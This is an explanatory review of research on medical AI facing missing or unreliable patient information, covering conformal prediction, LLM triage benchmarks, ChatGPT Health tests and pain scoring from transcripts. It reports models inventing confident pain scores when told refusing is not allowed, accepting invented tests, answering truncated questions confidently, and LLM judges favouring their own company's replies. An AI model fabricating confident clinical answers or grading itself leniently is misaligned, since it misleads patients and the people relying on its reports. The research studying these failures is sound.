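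Suppose a developer has 99 patients with known diagnoses whose records the model did not use in training. Each patient's error score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 90th, say 0.7, as the cutoff. For a new patient, the set of possible diagnoses includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.7 or less. If the model gives the patient an 80% probability of disease, "disease" scores 0.2 and "healthy" scores 0.8, so the set contains only "disease". If it gives 60%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the set contains both.

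This works with any model, provided that new patients resemble the 99, but the 90% is an average. Coverage across 1,000 patients would be exactly 90% even if the sets included the right answer for 846 of the 900 who had a scan (94%) and only 54 of the 100 who didn't (54%).

In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) studied a method that predicts a range of values for each patient. They proved that when developers fill gaps by imputation, the ranges still contain the true value at least as often as the target rate, averaged over all patients, whatever the reason for the gaps. In their simulations, though, the ranges barely widened as more inputs went missing, and for patients who lacked the most informative input, they contained the true value far less often than the target rate.

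Zaffran and colleagues fix this by giving the calibration patients the same gaps as the new patient. If the new patient has no scan, the software hides the calibration patients' scans too, recalculates their error scores and sets a new cutoff. They proved that this achieves the target for each pattern of missing data, but only if values are missing completely at random.

They also tested the method on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting their level of platelets, which help blood clot, on arrival at hospital. Ordinary conformal prediction met the 90% coverage target on average but fell short for patients with complete data. The new method raised coverage for that group above 90%, and for every pattern of missing data they compared, it brought coverage closer to the target with narrower ranges. This is direct evidence from real patients about the method's confidence, although the team left out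 seven patterns with too few people to assess.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) sets a separate cutoff for each combination of available sources. One test paired images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. With a single cutoff, coverage was 89% when both sources were present and 67% when one was missing. With separate cutoffs, it was 89% in both situations. The model was 71% accurate with both sources, about the same as comparison models without the conformal step.

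The single cutoff may look worse here than it would in practice. It covered only 74% of all test cases, which shouldn't happen if the calibration and test cases had the same mix of missing data.

Coverage improved, but the average set grew from 1.8 to 5.7 of the ten digits. In another test, the model had to judge whether a passage from a talk was humorous, and at least 72% of the sets contained both "yes" and "no". In a clinic, this would be like telling most patients that they may or may not have the disease.

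Separate cutoffs also need a lot of data. Moayedikia recommends about 100 calibration cases for each combination of sources. Three sources have 7 combinations, but ten have 1,023 and would require more than 100,000 cases. The method doesn't need values to be missing at random, but the calibration patients must lack data for the same reasons as new patients. Moayedikia removed sources artificially, and so didn't test this requirement.

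Later work tries to reach the target coverage for each pattern of missing data, whatever the reason for the gaps. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, use multiple imputation and then reweight the calibration data to correct the ranges. Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, use decision trees that handle missing values directly. Fan, Vo and colleagues predicted the length of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV from 300 inputs, with 50 patterns of missing data among 2,331 test cases. On average, coverage fell short of 90% by less than half a percentage point, but for a few patterns it was below 85%. Those patterns were very rare in the calibration data, so the method was least reliable for patients with unusual gaps.

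Meeting the coverage target for every pattern of missing data would not guarantee fewer missed patients. If 5% of people without a scan have a disease, software that calls all of them healthy is right 95% of the time, which exceeds the 90% target, but it misses every case. The trauma and intensive-care tests can't show whether this happens, because they involved predicting platelet levels and lengths of stay instead of diagnoses.

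To limit missed cases, a developer could set a cutoff using only people who have the disease, so that the prediction set includes "disease" for at least 90% of them. To do the same for people without a scan, the developer would need calibration patients who have the disease and lack a scan. If 5% of people without a scan have the disease, finding 100 such patients would take about 2,000 people without a scan.

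## Language models given only part of a patient's story

To test how language models handle unmentioned symptoms, researchers have begun removing parts of patients' stories and checking whether the models' replies become more cautious.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an invented patient. A 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it began as she lifted a suitcase, peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life. Doctors call this a thunderclap headache, and it can be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The tool doesn't ask how the headache began. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, advises against a lumbar puncture (a test of spinal fluid that can detect such a bleed) and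 assigns her to routine follow-up. Similar errors had appeared in a large simulation a few months earlier.

### Headache histories with most of the facts removed

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, built that simulation at Imperial College London. They generated 1,000 consultations, spread evenly over 33 causes of headache and facial pain. For each patient, a program picked a diagnosis, set the symptoms that the international headache classification requires for it, and filled in the other details at random. A simulated doctor then asked scripted questions. A language model wrote the answers, so that some patients were brief and precise while others rambled or spoke limited English.

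The full script contained 40 facts, such as how long the headaches last. Some consultations covered all 40, and others covered only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, so the shortest histories had eight facts. Auger and Scott gave each transcript to GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. They asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses and for several decisions, including whether the patient should have a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture. For each test, the model could recommend it, advise against it or answer that it was inappropriate to decide.

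| Measure | Model | Complete history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that it was inappropriate to decide on a test | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 5.27 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 5.42 | 5.26 |

Given complete histories, GPT-5.2 listed the right diagnosis among its candidates 97.5% of the time, so it had the necessary medical knowledge. When four-fifths of the facts were removed, it still gave a definite answer to 86% of the questions about tests and listed no more diagnoses than before.

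The lists became less accurate for the most dangerous conditions. Both models always included migraine and tension headache for patients who had them, even with the shortest histories, but almost any list of five causes of headache will include those two. For patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis or acute glaucoma, the lists included the right diagnosis at most half the time with the shortest histories. With 33 diagnoses and five levels of completeness, each of these results is based on only about six patients.

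A definite answer can be the cautious one. A doctor who doesn't know how a headache started may order a CT scan, and a model may reasonably do the same. GPT-5.2 recommended a CT scan for 47.8% of all patients and GPT-5-mini for 20.1%. Definite answers against a test are more worrying. Auger and Scott report that, when given incomplete transcripts, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in 100% of subarachnoid haemorrhage cases. The need for this test depends on whether 12 hours have passed since the bleed, so when a transcript didn't give the time of onset, the models should have answered that it was inappropriate to decide.

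The clearest reassuring errors were in follow-up advice, where GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or routine follow-up for up to 54.8% of emergencies that threatened the patient's life or sight. That figure seems to come from about 42 patients (95% interval 40.5% to 69.0%). The odds of an unsafe triage answer from GPT-5.2 were about three times as high for female patients as for male patients.

These rates don't apply directly to a clinic. The simulation contained as many patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage as with tension headache, whereas in practice the haemorrhage is far rarer. The models also received finished transcripts and couldn't ask the patient anything, so the test shows whether they recognised that information was missing, but not whether they would have asked for it.

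### Asking, reassuring or sending the patient to a doctor

In *CARE-BENCH*, by Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), asking a question can be the correct answer. They rewrote material from online and mock consultations as 500 cases in which the patient reveals more at each step. At each step, one of four actions is correct: asking for more information, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending a non-urgent visit to a clinician, or recommending urgent care. Eleven models wrote ordinary replies, and GPT-5.5 sorted each into one of the four categories.

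The models did this twice. The first time, they were given only the patient's words. The second time, they were also given a short instruction to be brief and safe, and to ask targeted questions when they needed more information to choose an action.

| Information the patient has given | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough to choose an action (74 steps) | 19.0% | 33.5% |
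| Enough (195 steps) | about 56% | 66.9% |

Even when the instruction mentioned asking questions, the models got two-thirds of the underspecified steps wrong. But most of the wrong replies did not tell the patient to manage alone. Of the 814 replies given with the instruction, about 273 asked for more information and 338 recommended a non-urgent visit to a clinician. The remaining 203 or so recommended self-care or urgent care, so at most a quarter of the replies recommended self-care before the model knew enough. Without the instruction, that share could have been as high as 46%. A needless appointment has a cost, but the clinician can ask the question that the model skipped.

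The scoring probably also understates how often the models asked questions, because a reply that both recommended a clinician and asked a question was counted as recommending a clinician. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT told the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen emergency warning signs, and only then asked whether the room was spinning and whether the user had eaten. A dizzy person might not have read as far as those questions.

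In the main test, replies also had to stop after about 225 words, which could cut off questions at the end. Hua and colleagues checked for replies that the limit might have spoiled, but counted only replies less urgent than the correct action. Asking for information is the least urgent of the four actions, so the check could not find replies that had lost their questions.

A model can also appear to account for missing information when it just recommends care readily to every patient. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of the steps that called for urgent care, but it recommended a clinician in 56.9% of the steps that didn't yet call for one. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6% of those steps, but it failed to recommend a clinician in 63.7% of the steps where the patient needed one. These models seem to have different thresholds for recommending care, and a lower threshold doesn't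 show that a model has detected what the patient left out.

### Messages cut in half

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed information more simply. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing language models. Four models replied to the shortened conversations. A good reply acknowledged that something was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. A confident, definite answer counted as over-commitment.

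The same four models then acted as judges and marked all 200 replies.

| Model | Over-commitment, judged only by GPT-5.5 | Judged by the other companies' models | Judged by all four, clinical gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 32% |

The last column excludes messages whose cuts removed nothing a clinician would need. Afrasyab examined 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable and seven asked for help with tasks such as rewriting a text, with some in both groups. A confident reply to these messages may have been reasonable. The last column also counts a reply as over-committed unless more than half the judges approved it, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in all three, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper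 model than the others, did worst.

Some of the failures show how strong a model's tendency to answer can be, even when the message is incomplete. One message ended partway through a question about taking a single line of cocaine. Gemini pointed out that the question seemed incomplete, but then guessed the rest and confidently answered the question it had guessed. Another user described their cholesterol results and was cut off at "I'd like". Grok interpreted the results and made a recommendation, although the user hadn't yet said what they wanted.

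These cuts were easier to notice than most real gaps. Of the 33 messages that Afrasyab examined, 24 ended mid-word, a visible sign that something was missing. The woman with the headache, by contrast, wrote complete sentences. Afrasyab recommends that future tests delete a single clinical fact and leave the message fluent, which would be closer to her situation.

### Models as judges of caution

Afrasyab's results are also relevant to how far language models can be trusted as judges. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5's judgments alone showed it over-committing less than Grok, but the other judges' showed it over-committing more.

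Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient overall, approving 84% of all replies compared with 72% for Grok, the strictest judge. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab still found an advantage of about ten percentage points when GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, though with so few replies this could be chance. The evidence for favouritism is somewhat better across all four models. Of the 24 ways to pair the four judges with the four models, matching each judge with its own company's model showed the most favouritism, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Each company supplied only one model, so the cause might instead be a preference for a familiar writing style.

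Two independent clinicians, who rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them, were generally stricter than the four model judges. One clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, while the model judges approved between 66% and 84% of the same replies. The stricter clinician judged nearly half the replies overconfident, about twice the model judges' average rate. All four model judges were clearly more lenient than this clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Afrasyab also rated the replies and paid for the study through his own company, but these comparisons don't depend on his ratings.

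Of the 50 replies, GPT-5.5 approved 17 that the stricter clinician rejected. A developer who used its verdicts as a training reward would have reinforced many replies that this clinician considered overconfident. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the whole panel made little difference unless at least three of the four judges had to agree. The panel approved 16 of the replies the clinician had rejected when two votes were enough, 12 when three were needed, and eight when all four were.

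The two clinicians disagreed about 13 of the 50 replies, however, and it isn't obvious which of them should set the standard. Afrasyab suggests that they may differ on principle, since some clinicians want a model to ask questions before giving any advice, and others accept conditional advice if the model states its uncertainty.

Language models are more reliable on narrower tasks. In CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 only had to identify which action a reply recommended, not judge whether it was wise. One human reviewer agreed with it on 95% of 120 replies, and another on 85%.

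### Whether stated confidence falls

A model that answers too readily could still be useful if it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, without changing the questions. GPT-5's confidence stayed at about 80%, and its accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. It had no good reason to lower its confidence, since nothing was missing, though the researchers describe this stability as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a more serious problem. With or without a warning, it was at least 97% confident on average but got half the questions wrong.

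In the second test, the team replaced each question's right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Confidence on the original questions | Confidence with the right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
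| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

The table omits the fifth model, Llama-3-8B, because its published figures don't add up.

GPT-5 chose the new option least often of the four models, but its stated confidence fell the most. Software that flagged every answer with a confidence of 80% or less for a clinician to check would have caught about three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers in this test. It would probably also have flagged many correct answers to ordinary questions, because GPT-5's confidence on those questions averaged only 81%.

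This test only loosely imitates missing patient data. The questions still contained all their clinical details, and "insufficient information" is an odd way to describe a question whose right answer isn't listed. Afrasyab ran a similar test with the option "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models it might be the right choice. On the same bank of exam questions, his four models chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 81% for the models in the table. His models were newer, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

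*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) examined how confident language models were when they made the triage errors that matter most. It turned emergency department records from Boston into simulated patient-clinician conversations. Eleven models rated each patient's urgency from these conversations on the hospital's five-level scale, where 1 is the most urgent. An error counted as severe if a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient whom staff had placed at level 1 or 2.

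Most of the models that made enough severe errors to compare were roughly as confident in those errors as in their correct ratings, or more confident, so a clinician could not have used the models' confidence to spot the errors. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the newest models in any of these tests, which were less confident when they badly underrated a patient's urgency. They also made fewer large errors than several of the open models. However, GPT-5.6 still rated 37% of patients as less urgent than staff had, and Claude Fable 5 underrated 41%.

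Zhu and colleagues did not remove anything from the conversations, so their test can't show whether confidence falls as information goes missing. But the models still had only partial stories. After ten exchanges, the conversations had covered 66% of the facts the simulated patients could have reported, and 86% of those most important for triage. When the models asked the questions themselves, they obtained 58% to 68% of the facts in ten rounds, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did no better than some small open models.

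There is other evidence that a system's confidence can help separate good answers from bad ones. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary-care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations. That figure covers only the cases in which the system's confidence passed a set level, and agreement among the excluded cases was 87.0%. Sivanathan and colleagues object that such a filter hides the difficult patients, but it also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one.

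### Reasoning from silence

Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, argue that language models handle missing information badly because of how developers train them. They call the missing skill "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it. When a history is sparse, a good clinician considers more diagnoses, is more willing to order tests, and asks questions before deciding.

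Their argument starts from the two main stages of training. The first trains a model to predict the next words, which teaches it to continue a text but not to detect what is missing from it. In the second, developers adjust the model towards replies that people prefer, which tend to be helpful and agreeable. Neither stage penalises missing a brain haemorrhage more than ordering a needless scan. The model therefore answers from the information it is given, and in effect treats an unmentioned symptom as absent.

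The point that some errors are worse than others is sound, and it would apply even to a model whose probabilities were perfect. Suppose that 1% of people who report a headache as briefly as the invented woman have a haemorrhage. A harmless headache is by far the most likely explanation, but if missing a haemorrhage is 199 times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold for scanning is 1 / (1 + 199), or 0.5%, so she should have one.

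Asking a question first would be better still. Suppose that 8% of these people would say, if asked, that the pain peaked within seconds, and that their risk is 10%, while everybody else's is 0.2%. Asking this one question would spare 92 of every 100 people a scan. If a needless scan counts as one unit of harm, the expected loss per person is 0.99 units when everybody has a scan and 0.44 when the tool asks first. The tool in the example neither recommended a scan nor asked the question, although it had listed a haemorrhage among the possible diagnoses when prompted.

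The explanation based on training is less certain. Models learn from text that includes consultations, and when a patient says only that they have a headache, the most probable next line is a question. Learning to predict text can therefore teach a model to ask. People who rate replies can also reward caution, and developers can choose raters who do. In CARE-Bench, a short instruction raised the share of correct replies to underspecified steps from 19.0% to 33.5%, which suggests that models have some of this ability but don't always use it.

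Afrasyab's results are also hard to explain by the two stages alone. Claude Opus 4.8 over-committed in 8% of its replies, about a quarter of Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate, although both models' developers use some form of both stages. For 26 of the 50 shortened messages, none of the four models over-committed. If training on probable text and human preferences made this failure inevitable, it should have been much more common. Other details of training must matter, or the larger models must be better at noticing gaps.

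However, a model that notices one kind of gap may overlook another. Afrasyab also gave the four models 100 multiple-choice exam questions that lacked the patient's description but included an option for not having enough information. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the conversations, did worst on these, picking a definite answer 20% of the time, compared with 10% for Grok. With 300 questions, the figures were 22% and 9%. On a second set of exam questions, all four models picked a definite answer at least 86% of the time, but many of those questions can be answered without the description. The clearest successes in the conversations also came from a test in which most messages visibly broke off, so they are weak evidence that any model can reason from silence as Sivanathan and colleagues define it.

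None of these experiments changed how a model was trained, so they don't test the proposed cause. To test it, researchers would need to train two copies of one model with different rewards and give both the same incomplete histories.

### Members of the public as patients

In most of these tests, a program or a researcher decided what to leave out. Real people leave things out for their own reasons, and they also have to understand and act on the reply. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, three language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios when given a prepared description. Members of the public using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% and did no better than a control group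 without AI.

Incomplete descriptions explain only part of the drop. The models often mentioned the correct condition during the conversation, but they failed to ask for the missing detail or the person's final decision didn't take the condition into account. A test that scores only a model's reply to an incomplete message can't detect this second problem. A model could also get better at recognising gaps without leaving people better informed, if its questions and warnings are as easy to overlook as those in the reply about dizziness.

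The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in the spring of 2024. They are much older than the models in Afrasyab's test, and older still than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so the 34.5% figure is probably a poor guide to how often people would succeed with a current model. The gap in performance between prepared descriptions and real conversations may persist with current models, but measuring it would require a new study with real users. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this and other triage research, Ranji advises patients not to use publicly available language models for diagnosis or triage for now, and argues that the decisive test will be how the models perform in real triage.

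## Inputs that are present but cannot be trusted

Software can detect a missing blood test because its field is empty, but an unreliable input fills the field. If a nurse types a height of 1.47 metres instead of 1.74, or a patient tells a chatbot that a crushing chest pain is only a twinge, the record looks complete. The software has nowhere to attach a missing indicator, so by default it treats the value as true.

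### Treating a recorded value as evidence

Statisticians correct for this by treating the recorded value as evidence about the true one. The software works out how probable each true value is, given the recorded value:

P(true value | recorded value) = P(recorded value | true value) × P(true value) / P(recorded value)

It then averages the risks over the possible true values, as it would for a missing value.

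Suppose a triage tool includes a question about a warning symptom that one in five similar patients has. As with the hypothetical blood test, the risk of serious disease is 30% with the symptom and 2% without it. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the symptom. If half of them play it down and answer no, and the other 800 patients truthfully answer no, then 100 of the 900 who answer no (11%) have the symptom. The risk after a "no" is therefore 0.11 × 0.30 + 0.89 × 0.02, or 5.1%, but a tool that treats the answer as true uses 2%. If the threshold for action is 5%, correcting the risk changes the decision from no action to action.

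If only a tenth of the 200 denied the symptom, the risk after a "no" would be 2.7%. If all of them did, the risk would be 7.6%, the same as if nobody had asked.

For a measurement with random error, the correction moves the reading towards the average:

best estimate = average + λ × (reading − average)

λ = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

This holds when both the true values and the errors follow bell curves. If true blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 and the errors have one of 10, λ is 225 / 325, or about 0.69. With an average of 130, the correction changes a reading of 180 to about 165. This makes an alarming reading less alarming, so the correction is not always cautious.

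Measuring an input's error rate requires checking a sample against a better source outside the record, for example by comparing what patients told a chatbot with what a doctor later found. A model trained on equally unreliable readings needs no correction for those errors, because it has already learned the weaker link between reading and outcome. Nobody can enter an error rate for each sentence a language model reads. The weight the model gives a statement depends on its training, and researchers have to measure it by testing the model.

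### ChatGPT Health with the facts supplied

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. The following month, Nature Medicine published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and blood results. They tested the service on these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race, gender and access to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

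In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had already set the right level for each vignette, though for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

ChatGPT Health gave 64 responses about patients who clearly needed the emergency department. It under-triaged the patient in 33 of them (51.6%), rating the case as less urgent than it was, and was correct in the other 31. All 64 responses concerned either worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

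| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Missing data can't explain the errors in the last column. The asthma patient's message included a low oxygen level, raised carbon dioxide, and a peak flow (the fastest rate of breathing out) of 320 against a personal best of 520. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis cases, it identified the condition but treated normal potassium or steady vital signs as reassuring. Those normal values were accurate, but it gave them too much weight.

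Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages of real patients. Their results are mixed on this point. ChatGPT Health missed ketoacidosis five times when it had measurements and never when it lacked them. Missing measurements also made it more cautious with patients who could safely stay at home. It recommended unnecessary care for these patients in 95% of responses without measurements and 34% of responses with them.

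ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was little help in finding the errors because it averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also gave the chatbots every fact needed for the decision. They reported high confidence for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, but 95.6% of all their confidence ratings were high.

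### What a relative's reassurance changed

The often-quoted odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of friends or family playing down symptoms is easy to misread. It applies only to the vignettes with two acceptable answers, and it compares the odds of any change from ChatGPT Health's usual answer, in either direction. The answer changed in 8 of 240 responses without the reassuring remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). Of those 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

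Few of these changes were unsafe, as only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range. When the patient needed prompt or emergency care and only one answer was right, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13.4% of responses with the remark and 17.9% without it. That difference could be due to chance.

Some change may be reasonable, because a relative who has watched the patient all day has evidence, and a little evidence can tip a borderline decision. Whether ChatGPT Health gave the remark too much weight depends on how often real relatives are wrong when they say it's nothing. The experiment can't measure that rate, because the team added the remark to every vignette regardless of how ill the patient was.

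### OpenAI's reply and a retest on newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the service for conversations with follow-up questions. The objection has some merit, since the prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. One of the journal's reviewers said the 16 conditions rarely changed the answer, so the 960 responses amounted to far fewer separate tests.

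In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer. They left out the reassuring remarks and other variations, and did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia.

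| Message | Answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | One of four letters | 20.8% | 84.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |

The 16.7% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, which pools all 16 conditions. On the versions of the vignettes that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health missed one emergency in four, and 80.0% of its answers to the 60 vignettes were acceptable. The newer models were therefore not much better overall, but they did use the asthma patient's measurements. When they answered with a letter, the only emergency they missed was the asthma patient without measurements, so these errors did coincide with missing data.

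The free-text errors are harder to interpret. Without blood results, the models told the ketoacidosis patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The language models that scored the replies used only the main recommendation, so they often counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text replies made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question the patient had no chance to answer.

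A model can also give good advice in free text but not when it has to answer with a letter. In a separate asthma case that the team wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 letter answers, but recommended it in all 25 free-text replies. The reference answers are also disputable. A doctor who reviewed a sample of replies thought that the asthma patient without measurements could reasonably see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors, so the 51.6% error rate depends heavily on whether the reference answer for asthma is right.

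### Transcripts with no information about pain

A transcript can be accurate word for word and still lack what a clinician would have heard in the patient's voice. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used recordings of 51 people reading neutral sentences aloud, such as one about a canoe sliding on planks, with one hand in warm or painfully cold water. Every few sentences, the participants rated their pain from 1 to 10. The sentences were in random order, so the words should have been unrelated to the pain.

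De and Pavuluri checked this by training the same simple classifier on the neutral sentences, once using the sound of the voice and once using the transcript. It distinguished people in pain from people at baseline with an AUROC of 0.622 using the voice and 0.489, about the same as guessing, using the transcript. A language model that reads only the transcript therefore has no basis for a pain score and should decline to give one.

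The team first asked seven models for a score, with instructions that allowed them to decline. They then told the models, in three different wordings, that a doctor needed a number immediately and that refusing was not an option. The last column shows how often a model gave a score with a stated confidence of at least 70%.

| Model | Declined when allowed to | Declined when told to answer (range across wordings) | Confident score when told to answer |
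|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% |

All seven models found the right number at least 94% of the time when the speaker had said it aloud, so they could read a transcript. Six also almost always declined to give a score when allowed to, so that test could not have predicted which models would invent a confident score under pressure.

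Declining probably failed to carry over because it depended on the instructions as well as the evidence. Llama declined 91% of the time when the prompt said that abstaining was acceptable, but only 58% when the prompt left this out, even without any pressure. When the prompt demanded a number, obeying the user conflicted with admitting ignorance, and small changes in wording affected which the model did. A developer who tried only one wording could have reported that GPT-5.2 declined 18% or 100% of the time, depending on the wording chosen.

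Some models gave the requested score but reported low confidence in it. When GPT-5.2 gave a score, its average stated confidence was 27%. In a further test that varied the speaker's stated race, every score it gave was 1, the lowest on the scale. The model was defaulting to the baseline score, with its low confidence as a warning. Nearly half the recordings had a pain rating of 1, so this guess would often be right. But if hospital software stored the score without the confidence, a patient in severe pain would appear to have almost none.

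In another prompt, the user claimed to have listened to the recording and suggested a score of about 8. Llama then gave a confident score 99% of the time and GPT-4o mini 42%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Someone who heard the recording does have evidence that the transcript lacks, but the models were told to judge from the transcript alone. A good reply could have reported the 8 as the user's opinion without confirming it.

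### Invented tests and signs

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models prompts based on 300 clinical cases, each containing one invented test, sign or condition. HealthDay gives the examples of a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

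A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random didn't significantly help. The study counted a reply as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail, so it doesn't show how often the detail would have changed a diagnosis or made a sick patient seem well.

Invented names should be easier for a language model to catch than a mistyped height. A test's absence from the training data is good reason to doubt it, but only another measurement can reveal a plausible wrong number. The models did better with a cautious prompt, which suggests that they could recognise some of the invented names but often treated them as real unless prompted to be cautious.

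Newer models may be better at this. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the suggested pain score, though resisting a user's opinion is different from spotting a fictitious test. A later Mount Sinai study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, some prompts were real hospital discharge notes to which the team had added one false recommendation. Eyal Klang, who worked on both studies, concluded that how a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct.

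Science-Based Medicine reports that the models were far more likely to accept misinformation written in a doctor's voice. Giving more weight to doctors is sensible if their statements contain fewer errors, but anyone can imitate their style. Hospital software could instead give the model the source of each statement. That would help when a patient's message sounds like a doctor's, but not when a genuine discharge note contains a false line. Someone would have to check that line against the rest of the record.

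## Training a language model to decline

Many of the language models described so far gave definite answers without the information to support them. Developers can try to change this by rewarding a model for declining to answer. If the reward is too small, the model keeps guessing, and if it is too large, the model learns to refuse everything.

### When declining pays

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one and gets *r* points for declining. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* points on average. That is more than *r* when

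*p* > (*r* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

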